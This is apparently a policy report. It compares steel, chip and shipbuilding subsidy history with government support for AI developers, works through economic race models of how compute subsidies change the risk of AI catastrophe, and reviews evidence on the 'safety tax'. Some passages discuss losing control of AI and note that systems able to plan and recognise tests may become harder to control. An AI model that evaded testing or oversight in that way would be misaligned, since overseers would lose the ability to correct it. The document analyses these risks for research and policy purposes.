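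Subsidies push the closing point lower still. The OECD reports that Chinese provinces and cities started 59 new support programmes for steel in 2025. Some paid mills according to their output or sales, which directly lowers the cost of producing another tonne. Others gave existing mills low-interest loans without requiring them to cut capacity. In 2024 the typical Chinese steelmaker received 15 times as much in subsidies, relative to its assets, as producers elsewhere. Local governments have strong reasons to subsidize steel, because a steelworks may be a city's largest employer and taxpayer, while most of the harm from overcapacity falls on other cities and countries.

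As a result, an efficient mill without support can close while a costly one with support survives. OECD analysts found that the more heavily subsidised a steel industry is, the weaker the link between a firm's market share and its efficiency or profits. China's share of world steel exports rose from 19% in 2019 to about 40% in the first half of 2026, according to Silva. Some importing countries welcomed the cheap steel, and the OECD's concern reflects the position of its members, whose mills compete with Chinese ones.

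### Chips: a price cartel and some real successes

Semiconductor subsidies have helped create companies that later flourished in open competition. Taiwan's government licensed chipmaking technology from the American company RCA in 1976, trained engineers at a public research institute, and in 1987 provided nearly half the capital for TSMC, now the dominant maker of AI chips. South Korea steered cheap credit to conglomerates such as Samsung, which became the world's largest maker of memory chips. Barwick and colleagues note that East Asian governments often made support conditional on performance and withdrew it from firms that fell short, which Latin American governments generally failed to do.

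Japan's success led to a trade conflict. In the late 1970s its government and five electronics companies shared the cost of a research programme on advanced chips, and by the mid-1980s Japanese producers dominated the market for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. When prices collapsed in 1985, most American producers, including Intel, stopped making it. The remaining producers accused Japanese companies of dumping, which means selling abroad below cost or below the price at home.

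The two governments settled in September 1986. The United States suspended its dumping cases, and in return Japanese companies agreed to sell at or above minimum prices, which the US Commerce Department calculated for each company from that company's cost records. Japan's trade ministry agreed to monitor export prices in other countries too. A confidential side letter recorded the American expectation that foreign companies' share of the Japanese chip market, then around 10%, would pass 20% within five years.

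Compliance was fairly easy to verify in the United States, because a handful of companies made the chips and had to hand over their accounts. It was harder elsewhere, because chips are small and traders could resell them through third countries. The United States imposed a penalty quickly and on its own judgement. In April 1987 the Reagan administration concluded that Japan was breaking the agreement and imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers and television sets.

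The agreement had harmful effects that its American supporters had not intended. The Japanese ministry pressed companies to make fewer chips so that prices would stay above the floor. When demand recovered in 1988, memory chips became scarce, and American computer makers paid much more for them while Japanese chipmakers earned large profits. Samsung, which the price floors did not bind, gained customers. After the European Community complained, a GATT panel found in 1988 that Japan had broken trade rules by controlling export prices to third countries. The foreign share of the Japanese market did pass 20% at the end of 1992. But the agreement did not restrict subsidies. It set prices and market shares, so in practice the two governments had organised a cartel.

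The current round of chip subsidies is larger, and its results are mixed. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing and an investment tax credit. TSMC received $6.6 billion of the manufacturing money for its Arizona site and now makes advanced chips there. Intel planned to open a plant in Ohio in 2025 but has delayed it until at least 2030. Japan offered TSMC up to 476 billion yen for a plant in Kumamoto, which opened in 2024 after less than two years of construction. The European Union aimed to make 20% of the world's chips by 2030, but its own auditors forecast in 2025 that it would reach 11.7%, and Intel cancelled a German plant for which the government had promised about €10 billion. Both successful plants belong to TSMC, which already knew how to make the chips and had customers waiting. TSMC might have built some of this capacity without the subsidies.

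China has set up three national chip funds since 2014, with combined capital of nearly 690 billion yuan. They helped build memory producers and a contract manufacturer, SMIC, that can make fairly advanced chips without the best foreign equipment. Local governments also backed failures, including a factory in Wuhan that never made a commercial chip. Trade ministers elsewhere worry most about the older designs used in cars and appliances. In October 2026, the ministers of 14 G20 members and Poland listed these "foundational semiconductors", but not AI chips, among the sectors where they saw or expected structural excess capacity (USTR, *Joint Ministerial Statement on Addressing Structural Excess Capacity and Production*, 2026).

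### What agreements could check and punish

The World Trade Organization's subsidy agreement, in force since 1995, covers most goods. It bans subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic parts. Governments may subsidize particular firms or industries in other ways, but another member can challenge those subsidies if they harm its producers.

The organisation has no inspectors, so verification relies on members' honesty. Members must report their subsidies, but many do so late, incompletely or not at all. Cheap loans from state-owned banks are especially hard to prove, because the complaining country has to show that the bank was exercising government authority and that its terms were better than the market's. Barwick and colleagues describe the missing data as a hurdle for officials judging subsidy disputes. Their own method needed 16 years of records and a model of the whole industry,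 so a trade panel would have trouble basing a ruling on it.

A country that wins its case can raise tariffs on the loser's goods if the loser doesn't comply, but enforcement is slow. American and European complaints about aid to Airbus and Boeing began in 2004 and ended with a truce in 2021. Since December 2019, a losing government has also been able to block a ruling by appealing, because the United States stopped the appointment of new appeal judges and none are left.

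Importing countries can act sooner by running their own investigations and imposing anti-dumping duties or countervailing duties, which are tariffs meant to cancel out a foreign subsidy. In steel, the average time from opening a case to the first provisional duties fell to 144 days in 2025, according to the OECD. But duties protect only the imposing country's market, and exporters find ways around them. The OECD examined more than 260 combinations of product and country after its members opened cases against China in 2023 and 2024. In 88 of them, China's exports of the product to Southeast Asia rose, and in 51 of those, Southeast Asia's exports of it to OECD countries then rose too. A firm can also avoid a duty by altering its product slightly, since steel comes in some 3,500 grades.

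AI falls largely outside these rules. They apply to goods, so they would cover a subsidy to a chip factory. Selling access to a model over the internet is a service, and the parallel agreement on services has no comparable limits on subsidies.

Import duties are hard to apply to ships, because a Greek owner can buy a Chinese ship, register it in Panama and never import it anywhere. To address this, the European Community, Japan, South Korea, Norway and the United States, among others, signed an agreement at the OECD in 1994. It would have banned most shipbuilding subsidies and let a country bring a case against a foreign yard that sold a ship too cheaply. If the yard refused to pay the resulting charge, other members could have stopped its later ships from loading or unloading in their ports. Dispute panels would have judged the cases, but governments would still have reported their own subsidies.

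This penalty was stronger than anything in the general trade rules, but nobody ever used it. Every signatory had to ratify the agreement, and the US Congress never passed the necessary law, largely because American naval shipyards opposed it. China had not signed, and talks that included China broke down in 2005. No agreement was in force when Chinese subsidies began in earnest in 2006.

Western Europe's steel quotas came closest to working. The treaty of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, let the European Commission limit production in a "manifest crisis". The Commission declared one in October 1980 and gave each steelmaker a quarterly quota for each main type of product. It could verify compliance well because steel is made in large mills and measured in tonnes, companies had to report their output, and inspectors could enter the works and read the books. It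 could also fine companies directly, without asking their governments, at about 75 ecus (the European currency unit of the time) for each tonne above quota. The German steelmaker Klöckner repeatedly exceeded its quotas and fought the fines in court, but the quota system survived.

The Commission combined the quotas with control over subsidies. Governments could support their steelmakers only in return for capacity cuts, and most aid had to stop by the end of 1985. Europe closed roughly 30 million tonnes of rolling capacity. But governments spent tens of billions of ecus in the process, buyers paid more for steel, and efficient mills had to limit their output so that weaker ones could survive. The Commission planned the quotas to last less than a year, but they lasted until 1988. The quotas also depended on import limits that Europe had negotiated with its main suppliers, because foreign mills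 would otherwise have taken the sales that European mills gave up.

Proposals to pace AI development would need a quantity that is just as easy to count. Computing power is the obvious candidate, but an inspector could count the chips in a data centre without knowing what they are computing.

The Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity has none of the Commission's powers. G20 leaders set it up in 2016 and the OECD hosts it, as the OECD's *2025 Ministerial Meeting of the Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity* (2025) recounts. China, which has most of the surplus, was a member at first. At a Paris meeting in September 2018, members agreed to cut capacity further where necessary and to work to eliminate the subsidies behind the excess, according to EU Reporter's *#SteelExcessCapacity*. China left the following year. Excess capacity shrank for a while, mainly because China was closing old mills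 under its own programme, then grew again.

The forum can verify only what its members find out and share. Under the monitoring plan in GFSEC (2025), members collect information from research, companies and outside experts about subsidies and ownership outside the group. The forum has no right to demand figures from China and cannot impose penalties. In October 2025 its ministers promised a framework for joint action, which DFAT's *Australia chairs the Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity* (2025) called a step towards a "potential plurilateral agreement", meaning one that only willing countries would join.

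They adopted that framework in Milwaukee on 30 September 2026. IANS's *US-led steel forum targets global overcapacity* (2026) reports that the members will work through their own legal systems, investigating imports and imposing duties where they see fit. They will also collect data on where steel was first melted and poured. This addresses the detour through Southeast Asia, because a coil rolled in Vietnam from Chinese slab would still count as Chinese. The 28 economies that worked on the plan buy almost 70% of internationally traded steel, according to the OECD, so together they could close off much of the export market. That would make overcapacity more expensive for the governments that pay for it, but the plan doesn't oblige them to close any mills. AISI, the American steelmakers' trade association, whose members benefit from new duties, supports joint action and considers existing trade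 rules inadequate.

Europe's quotas bound all the main producers, applied to something inspectors could measure, and came with fines that no national government could veto. The shipbuilding agreement had a credible penalty but never took effect, and the steel forum lost its most important producer. An agreement to limit AI subsidies would have to include at least the United States and China, and each would have to reveal support that it now has reasons to conceal.

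### Could AI become the "new steel"?

Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor of international affairs at George Washington University, thinks governments could repeat the history of steel. In July 2024, Aaronson (2024), in *AI could become the ‘new steel’ as overcapacity risk goes unnoticed*, pointed out that more than 60 countries were spending public money on AI. Each programme made sense for the country that paid for it, but together they could create more AI than anyone wanted. She lists four ways in which this could do damage:

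- Countries might dump their surplus abroad, making it easier for criminals and "rogue agents" to get hold of AI.
- Firms or governments might drop safeguards in order to attract and keep the large investments that AI needs.
- Governments competing with one another might hoard data or restrict access to technology, which would make it harder to cooperate on shared problems.
- Money spent on surplus AI would not be available for other technologies.

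Her argument starts with overcapacity, and so far there is little sign of it in AI. Anthropic now spends more than 20 times as much on compute in a quarter as it did in all of 2023, yet it took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Developers are signing contracts for computing power years ahead, whereas steel mills with a surplus cut prices and look for any buyer.

Present demand doesn't rule out a later glut. Shipyards also had full order books in 2007, and the yards that stood idle after 2009 were the ones that boom had attracted. The technology companies' $3 trillion of commitments likewise rest on forecasts. Some of today's demand comes from developers renting chips to train models that don't yet have customers. If investors became less willing to fund that training, this demand would shrink at once, but the data centres would remain.

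A glut in AI would also have a different cause from the one in steel, namely private investment more than government spending. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) puts US government spending on AI research at an estimated $3.1 billion for 2024, and Saudi Arabia's planned investment at $40 billion. Five American companies planned to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 alone. Private investors stop paying when they no longer expect a return, and the chips wear out or become outdated within years. A lasting surplus like steel's would become a danger if governments then kept data centres and developers going for national security reasons.

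Her worry about criminals and rogue agents looks well founded, but overcapacity adds little to the risk. Developers already give away models that are only months behind the best closed ones, and users can strip out the safeguards. Companies publish these weights even while compute is in heavy demand, perhaps to win users or weaken a rival. Dumping could make misuse somewhat easier, because a glut would add cheap second-hand chips on which more people could run such models at scale without a cloud provider watching.

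The need for capital also puts pressure on safeguards, and that need is at least as great in a boom. A developer that has to raise billions for its next model has a reason to release the current one early, whether or not there is spare computing power. A glut would add to the pressure by cutting revenue, as it does for steelmakers selling below full cost. However, scarce compute can also weaken safety, in a way Aaronson doesn't discuss. Testing a model uses chips that could be serving customers, so when chips are short, each hour of testing means lost sales. In a glut, testing would displace few sales. Overcapacity could therefore make developers more or less cautious overall, probably depending on whether they were struggling to survive.

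Governments are restricting access to technology, as Aaronson feared, but they are treating it as scarce. She describes American export controls on advanced chips, and countries that exclude foreign firms from their computing incentives or require local content. A steel-exporting country with too much capacity, by contrast, wants its rivals to buy more. The American plan of November 2026 to help the country's AI champions sell abroad is closer to the steel pattern, although its purpose is to win markets rather than to clear a surplus. Secrecy between governments matters most for safety where it keeps one country's inspectors from learning about failures in another's models.

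The opportunity cost exists even without a glut, because money and engineers that go into AI can't go elsewhere. The loss would be greater if much of the new capacity stood idle. This loss would affect safety only indirectly, for instance if public money for new data centres came out of the budget for regulators or independent research.

Aaronson wanted governments to take up the risk of a surplus in the G7, the G20 and the UN before one appeared. Acting early would help because no city yet depends on an unprofitable data centre for jobs the way some depend on a steelworks. But the G20's record is discouraging. In 2016 all its leaders, including China's, promised to deal with excess capacity in steel and other industries. Ten years later, in the statement published by USTR, 15 ministers, none of them from China, concluded that the problem had got worse.

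## When does a subsidy make AI development safer or more dangerous?

Cheaper compute lets a developer run more safety tests, but also train a more powerful model, which may be harder to keep safe. Most developers would do some of each, so a government that pays part of their compute bills can't assume that the subsidy will make AI safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modeled this choice mathematically in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, the effect of a subsidy depends mostly on how much harder safety becomes as performance improves, which nobody has measured well.

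### Developers that buy compute

Several developers compete for one prize, which stands for everything a company gains by winning the race to an advanced AI system. Each buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Two formulas turn the compute into results:

- performance: *p* = *B* · *X*ₚ^β
- safety: *s* = *A* · *X*ₛ^α · *p*^(−θ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *X*ₚ, *X*ₛ | Compute that the developer uses for performance and for safety |
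| *B*, *A* | How productive the developer is at performance and at safety |
| β | Percentage rise in performance from 1% more performance compute |
| α | Percentage rise in the odds of avoiding disaster from 1% more safety compute |
| θ | Percentage fall in those odds when performance rises by 1% |
| *r* | Price of a unit of compute, after any subsidy |
| *q* | The developer's chance of winning the prize, which is worth 1 |
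| *d* | What a disaster costs the developer |
| σ | Joint safety, the probability that no developer causes a disaster |

The model expresses safety as the odds, *s*, of avoiding disaster, which correspond to a probability of *s*/(1 + *s*). Odds of 9, or nine to one, mean a 90% chance. The exponent θ measures the tradeoff between safety and performance. If a developer with odds of 9 doubles its performance and spends nothing more on safety, its chance of avoiding disaster falls from 90% to 86% when θ is 0.5, to 82% when θ is 1 and to 76% when θ is 1.5. A negative θ would mean that better products are also safer. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were safe.

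They chose these formulas because experiments show that neural network performance tends to grow with compute in roughly this way. They acknowledge that there is much less evidence for safety.

A developer's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of everyone's total performance, so a developer that performs twice as well as its only rival wins two times in three. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. Joint safety is therefore the product of the individual probabilities, which for two developers at 90% is 81%. A disaster destroys the prize and also costs each developer *d*. The expected payoff is

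*u* = σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ)

or expected winnings, minus expected losses from disaster, minus the compute bill. Jensen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer can gain by departing alone. Harm to the public affects these choices only to the extent that it costs the developer something, through *d*.

### Cheaper compute for everyone

Substituting the formula for performance into the formula for safety gives

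*s* = (*A*/*B*^θ) · *X*ₛ^α · *X*ₚ^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies both inputs by *c*, the extra safety compute multiplies its odds of safety by *c*^α, and the extra performance divides them by *c*^(θβ). Together they multiply the odds by *c*^(α − θβ), so growth makes a developer less safe when θ is greater than α/β.

A higher price makes identical developers buy less of both kinds of compute, which reverses the effect. This leads to the paper's Claim 1, that when developers are identical, more expensive compute raises joint safety if and only if θ exceeds α/β. Below that threshold, more expensive compute lowers safety and a subsidy raises it.

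Suppose α = β = 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and two developers that are each 90% safe both double all their inputs. If θ is 1.5, each developer's odds of being safe fall from 9 to about 7.6, and joint safety falls from 81% to about 78%. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise to about 10.7 and joint safety to about 84%.

This example shows how the formulas respond to scale. It doesn't show an equilibrium, because developers can also change the mix of what they buy. A developer keeps buying each kind of compute until another dollar's worth adds only a dollar to its expected payoff. For two identical developers, that condition gives

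*rX*ₛ = σα(½ + *d*)/(1 + *s*)

*rX*ₚ = σβ[¼ − θ(½ + *d*)/(1 + *s*)]

The left-hand sides are what a developer spends on safety and on performance. If θ equals α/β and the price halves, both inputs double and the odds stay the same. If θ is higher, doubling both inputs would lower the odds. Lower odds make safety compute more valuable, so the developer shifts spending towards safety, which reduces the fall but doesn't reverse it. Suppose each developer would lose half the value of the prize in a disaster. With θ at 1.5, halving the price of compute then lowers joint safety only from 81% to about 80%, because developers buy 2.1 times as much safety compute but 1.8 times as much performance compute. With θ at 0.5, joint safety rises to about 83%.

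These changes are small, but they go in the same direction each time the price falls, and industrial policy can lower the price repeatedly. Cheap power for data centres, tax credits on chips and free computing time all reduce *r*. Tariffs on chips and limits on new data centres raise it, and in the model they improve safety exactly when a general subsidy harms it.

The same two conditions suggest a better-targeted subsidy, one that lowers only the price of safety compute. This raises the odds of a safe outcome at any positive θ, although developers respond by spending somewhat more on performance. A subsidy for performance compute alone reduces those odds. But the same chips are used for both, so a government would have to know what each developer was using them for.

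### Backing one developer

A government can also subsidize a single national champion. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can bring joint safety as close to 100% as the government likes, provided that developers lose something in a disaster (*d* > 0). But when θ is moderate or high, a small subsidy to that developer lowers safety.

The difference comes from how close the race is. If a developer's chance of winning is *q*, a 1% improvement in performance raises that chance by about *q*(1 − *q*) percentage points. In an even race between two developers, that is 0.25 points. A developer that already has a 95% chance gains less than 0.05 points, so it has little reason to chase performance and good reason to protect the prize it will almost certainly win. A small subsidy leaves the race close, and the developer spends part of the money on getting ahead. A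 very large subsidy leaves the rival with almost no chance, so the rival stops pushing for performance too, which makes it less dangerous as long as θ is positive.

A government following this advice would have to create a near-monopoly and outspend foreign governments. If the United States and China each gave their own champion a huge subsidy of the same relative size, each subsidy would cancel the lead that was supposed to make the other country's champion safe. The two companies would again compete with equally cheap compute, and Claim 1 would apply. The policy can therefore endanger both countries even if it would work for one country acting alone.

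When a government can't afford to end the race, it has to decide whom to help. Jensen and colleagues compare two developers, one twice as productive at performance as the other, and let the subsidized one buy compute at half price. When any developer can cause a disaster and θ is low, helping the less productive developer is safer, because both are willing to spend on safety and a wider gap would push the one behind to cut corners. When θ is high enough, helping the more productive developer is safer, because a bigger lead relieves it of pressure to sacrifice safety. At the highest values of θ that they examine, subsidizing neither developer is safest. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, helping the more productive developer is safer whenever θ is above −1.

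In the model, subsidizing the more cautious developer improves safety only in some cases. Caution can mean believing that safety is difficult, which the model represents as a low estimate of *A*. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is far easier than the other does, the government should subsidize the one that thinks it is hard, because the overconfident one would put nearly all of its subsidy into performance. When their beliefs are closer together, subsidizing the cautious developer can make AI development more dangerous.

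Caution can also mean that a developer expects to lose more from a disaster (a high *d*). Under many assumptions, the safer policy is then to subsidize the less cautious company. Jensen and colleagues explain that the reckless company responds more strongly to competition. If its careful rival gets the money, it spends less on safety to keep up. If it gets the money, it can compete a little less hard, while the careful company doesn't cut its safety spending by much. This policy rewards recklessness, so a company that knew the rule would have a reason to look reckless. The model doesn't include this incentive.

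Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of values, and they describe the results as robust observations rather than proofs. One of the results could still fail for a combination they didn't try.

### How other race models change the answer

Economists have modelled patent races since the 1970s, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman applied the idea to AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each of *n* teams has a random level of capability between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Enmity, *e*, measures how much teams dislike losing to one another, from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

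Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *se*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster also rises by ε. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero.

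Teams in this model don't buy anything, so the model can't be used to study how a subsidy affects the price of compute. It does support the case for a large lead. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. However, with two teams and the same numbers as before, making capabilities public raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%, because teams that know they are close race harder.

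*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to the question of subsidies. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and the effect of extra resources depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, each firm expects to gain from reaching its goal, and more resources per firm lower the risk of catastrophe once that goal is reached. Above that number, firms expect success to do more harm than good but keep racing because a rival's catastrophe would hit them anyway, and more resources per firm raise the risk. In both cases, more resources bring the goal closer.

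Explaining the implications for governments, Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can invest in both safety and new capabilities (UChicago Harris, 2026). The model also supports the case for a public project that puts safety before speed, since this can make private rivals more cautious. Such a project differs from the champion in Jensen and colleagues' model, where the favoured company still wants to win and becomes careful only because its lead is so large.

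Slowing the race reduces risk because it gives safety research more time to catch up. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the size of this effect for three developers moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. In the model, racing developers take 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of compute that goes to capability research, they take 69 months and the probability falls to 4.1%. Requiring every developer to devote 25% of its compute to safety, without otherwise slowing the race, lowers the probability only to 53.6%.

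Those percentages illustrate an argument and aren't forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and assumes that racing developers put half their compute into capability research. But the comparison shows that subsidies for safety work have a weakness, because they don't remove the reward for arriving first. In Gan's main case, that reward accounts for most of the difference between racing and the common limit.

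Developers in Gan's model set one speed for the whole race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up or pause at any moment. Safety advances at its own steady rate, and danger appears only when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. The firms race if that danger is low. If it is high, they hold back even without government orders, because a disaster would end both firms' profits. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a secret lead has time to grow before the other firm can react. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increased the danger, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they can't use information to reward a rival's restraint.

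*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about whether shared danger leads to restraint. In its model, a catastrophe harms both rivals whichever moves first, so it cancels out when each compares moving first with moving second, and each acts on the fear of being overtaken. The models differ on whether one developer's restraint changes the total risk. If it does, a government can improve safety by making restraint cheaper, but a subsidy for restraint achieves very little if a rival will build the dangerous system regardless.

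### No entry, known risks and a well-meaning government

The model by Jensen and colleagues keeps the number of developers fixed, and they say that adding entry and exit would be worthwhile. New developers could matter more than any change in the behaviour of existing ones. If each developer is 90% safe, their joint safety falls from 81% with two developers to 73% with three and 59% with five. Free computing time for start-ups could add developers, as entry subsidies added shipyards in China. Subsidies can also keep a weak developer in the race after it would otherwise have given up. The model therefore probably understates the danger of subsidies that anyone can claim.

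It also assumes that developers know how dangerous their systems are and that, even when their beliefs differ, each knows what the other believes. Real developers don't know α or θ, and neither do governments. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines how much such ignorance worsens the choices of a regulator that has to fix the shares of compute in advance. Across 13 versions of how safety research might work, the regulator loses little by not knowing how productive the research is. In the main case, its choice is within 0.15 percentage points of the best available one in every version where safety work has no effect on capability. The loss reaches 5.9 points if safety work also makes models more capable. This is encouraging for anyone who has to act under uncertainty, but in several versions even the best available rule leaves a probability of catastrophe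 above 90%.

Even a subsidy reserved for safety research can speed up the race if it funds a technique that also makes models more useful, as a technique for making them follow instructions might. But refusing to pay for anything with commercial value would exclude some of the most effective safety work.

In the model, the government wants only to make disaster less likely, knows each developer's type and can set each one a different price. A real government may also want to win the AI race, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse. Such a government would back its most productive developer whatever the value of θ, and could cite the model's results when they supported this choice. It would also be slow to withdraw the subsidy if the developer became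 careless.

Even a well-meaning government would have trouble checking what it had paid for. Jensen and colleagues suggest offering developers a discount on compute in return for a commitment to a certain level of safety. An auditor would then have to separate safety work from capability work. Gan notes that Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool and plans it as a total rather than by task. The company estimated, using best-effort labels, that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. A subsidy worth billions of dollars would give every developer a reason to count borderline work as safety.

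The assumption of a single fixed prize matters most to the case for a dominant champion. In the theoretical model, a company that has secured the prize gains nothing from better performance. Jensen and colleagues point out that the result no longer strictly holds if developers value performance for its own sake, for instance because they want advanced AI sooner. Real developers sell access to each new AI model and earn more when it is better, so even one without serious rivals has a reason to keep advancing.

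In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that earn profits continuously. If its rival's technology stays constant, a firm in the model keeps advancing as long as this raises its profits by a larger percentage each year than the annual risk of disaster. The paper doesn't study subsidies, but the rule suggests that the form of a payment matters. Suppose another year of development would raise a firm's annual profits from $10 billion to $11 billion and carry a 7% risk of disaster. The gain is 10%, so the firm continues. If a government also paid it a flat $10 billion a year for as long as it survived, the same progress would raise its total income by only 5%, and it would do better to stop. A grant that rose steeply with capability would push it to continue. Governments usually prefer this kind of grant, because they want results for their money.

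### How large is the tradeoff?

Under Claim 1, the threshold for θ is 1 if safety and performance respond equally to compute. A general subsidy would then do harm only if doubling performance, with no more compute for safety, more than halved the odds of avoiding disaster. To measure θ directly, researchers would need to compare models of different capability that had received the same safety effort, and to know each model's chance of causing a disaster.

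Researchers usually measure the "safety tax", the capability lost when they train an existing model to be safer. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's score on reasoning tasks after safety training, and counts no tax if the score stays the same or rises. θ, by contrast, describes how much harder the next, more capable model will be to make safe.

One experiment is relevant to both. *Safety Tax* (2025) followed models through two stages of training. The first improved their reasoning but made them less safe, as expected if θ is positive. The second restored their safety but reversed some of the reasoning gains. The experiment used two sets of safety examples, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the set that produced the safer model also did more damage to its general abilities. The survey found that several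 methods reduce this loss, though a slight one remains.

Part of the safety tax, the capability a model loses through safety training, seems to come from poor methods. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that safety examples written by people or other models don't match how the model being trained normally reasons, and that rewriting them to match improves the tradeoff between safety and capability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding specially written text to a model's training data has only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It also observes that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method when the tax is low. Public money spent on developing low-tax methods could therefore do more than the same money spent on chips, since every developer could use the results without any change in the price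 of compute.

Some evidence also suggests that capability and safety need not conflict. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness scaled similarly with model size. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found no clear relationship between size and safety tax in 17 models, although the tax there was a tendency to refuse sensitive questions about culture. How developers trained the models mattered more than size. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which tested 32 models, the three that best resisted attempts to make them misbehave were all reasoning models. According to the same study, further training, and training one model on another's output, can weaken safety. Reasoning ability probably helps a model apply safety rules it has learned, but training that improves reasoning can also make the model less likely to follow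 those rules unless developers reinforce them.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) surveys such studies and concludes that the tax depends on how researchers train and test the models, and that they shouldn't assume it is unavoidable. Together, the experiments suggest a modest tradeoff for today's ordinary safety training. They don't show that θ is below 1 for the disasters in the race models, because most test whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests. Keeping control of a system that can plan, recognise tests and act on other computers may get harder much faster than refusal training does as capability grows.

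Developers' safety spending doesn't settle the matter either. Under the equilibrium conditions above, a developer spends little on safety if it believes its odds are already good, if a disaster would do it little harm or if safety compute accomplishes little. Anthropic's 6% fits any of these explanations. Gan recalls that OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI over four years. Neither figure measures how much the compute improved safety. Developers also give up time for safety. Gan reports that Anthropic has delayed releases and limited early access to models so that safety measures could keep pace.

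*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives a reason to expect the tradeoff to differ between kinds of harm. Much safety spending also improves the product, and customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, so competition should encourage developers to prevent many common accidents. For these, θ may be low or even negative, much as good maintenance can make a nuclear plant safer and more productive. Rare catastrophes are different because customers can't observe how well a developer has guarded against them. The paper also argues that leading companies neglect the research needed to prevent such catastrophes, and cites reports that they have rushed tests for dangerous capabilities. A compute subsidy could therefore make everyday products more reliable while making a catastrophe more likely, and a government that judged the subsidy by accident reports would notice only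 the improved reliability.

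## How are governments supporting and steering AI developers now?

At the end of 2026, few governments ask for safety work in return for paying for a developer's chips, though they could. Governments support developers with money, computing power and state contracts, and constrain them with legal powers to demand information and requests to see models before release. Different officials usually run the support and the constraints under different laws, so a developer can often get the support whatever its safety record.

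### American money and contracts

Federal support in the United States mostly makes construction cheaper and faster. A tax law passed in July 2025 lets a company deduct the whole cost of new equipment, including AI chips, in the first year of use. Companies previously had to spread much of the deduction over several years. At the 21% federal tax rate, a company that buys $10 billion of chips gets $2.1 billion of tax relief at once, if it has enough profit to deduct the cost from. The law therefore helps Google and Microsoft more than it helps a developer that is still losing money.

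In the same month, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, open federal land to them and offer loans, grants or tax incentives to qualifying projects. Projects can qualify by size, for example by investing $500 million or adding more than 100 megawatts of power demand. Support under the tax law and the order does not depend on which models are trained in a data centre or how its tenants test them. The November 2026 plan to name national champions would add help with foreign sales, and Trump has also shown interest in the government taking equity stakes in the leading developers.

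State purchasing is small by comparison. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, while Anthropic alone took in more than $16 billion in the first half of 2026. But the contracts also bring classified work and a reputation for reliability. The administration's best-known condition on purchases is that agencies may not buy language models they judge to be ideologically biased. Agencies must also test AI they use for high-stakes decisions, such as who receives benefits. This protects the people affected by those decisions but doesn't make a model less useful to an attacker. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts that in early 2026 Anthropic wanted conditions of its own. It refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and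 the Pentagon objected.

### From mandatory reports to voluntary access

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill government orders first and to answer questions about what their industry can produce. President Biden used the second power in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which required the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected their model weights and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

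The department began demanding reports in early 2024, and that September it proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reporting. It never finished the rule, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. While the requirement lasted, a developer had to report its test results but didn't have to pass any test. The reporting threshold was also high, at about five times the compute used to train GPT-4.

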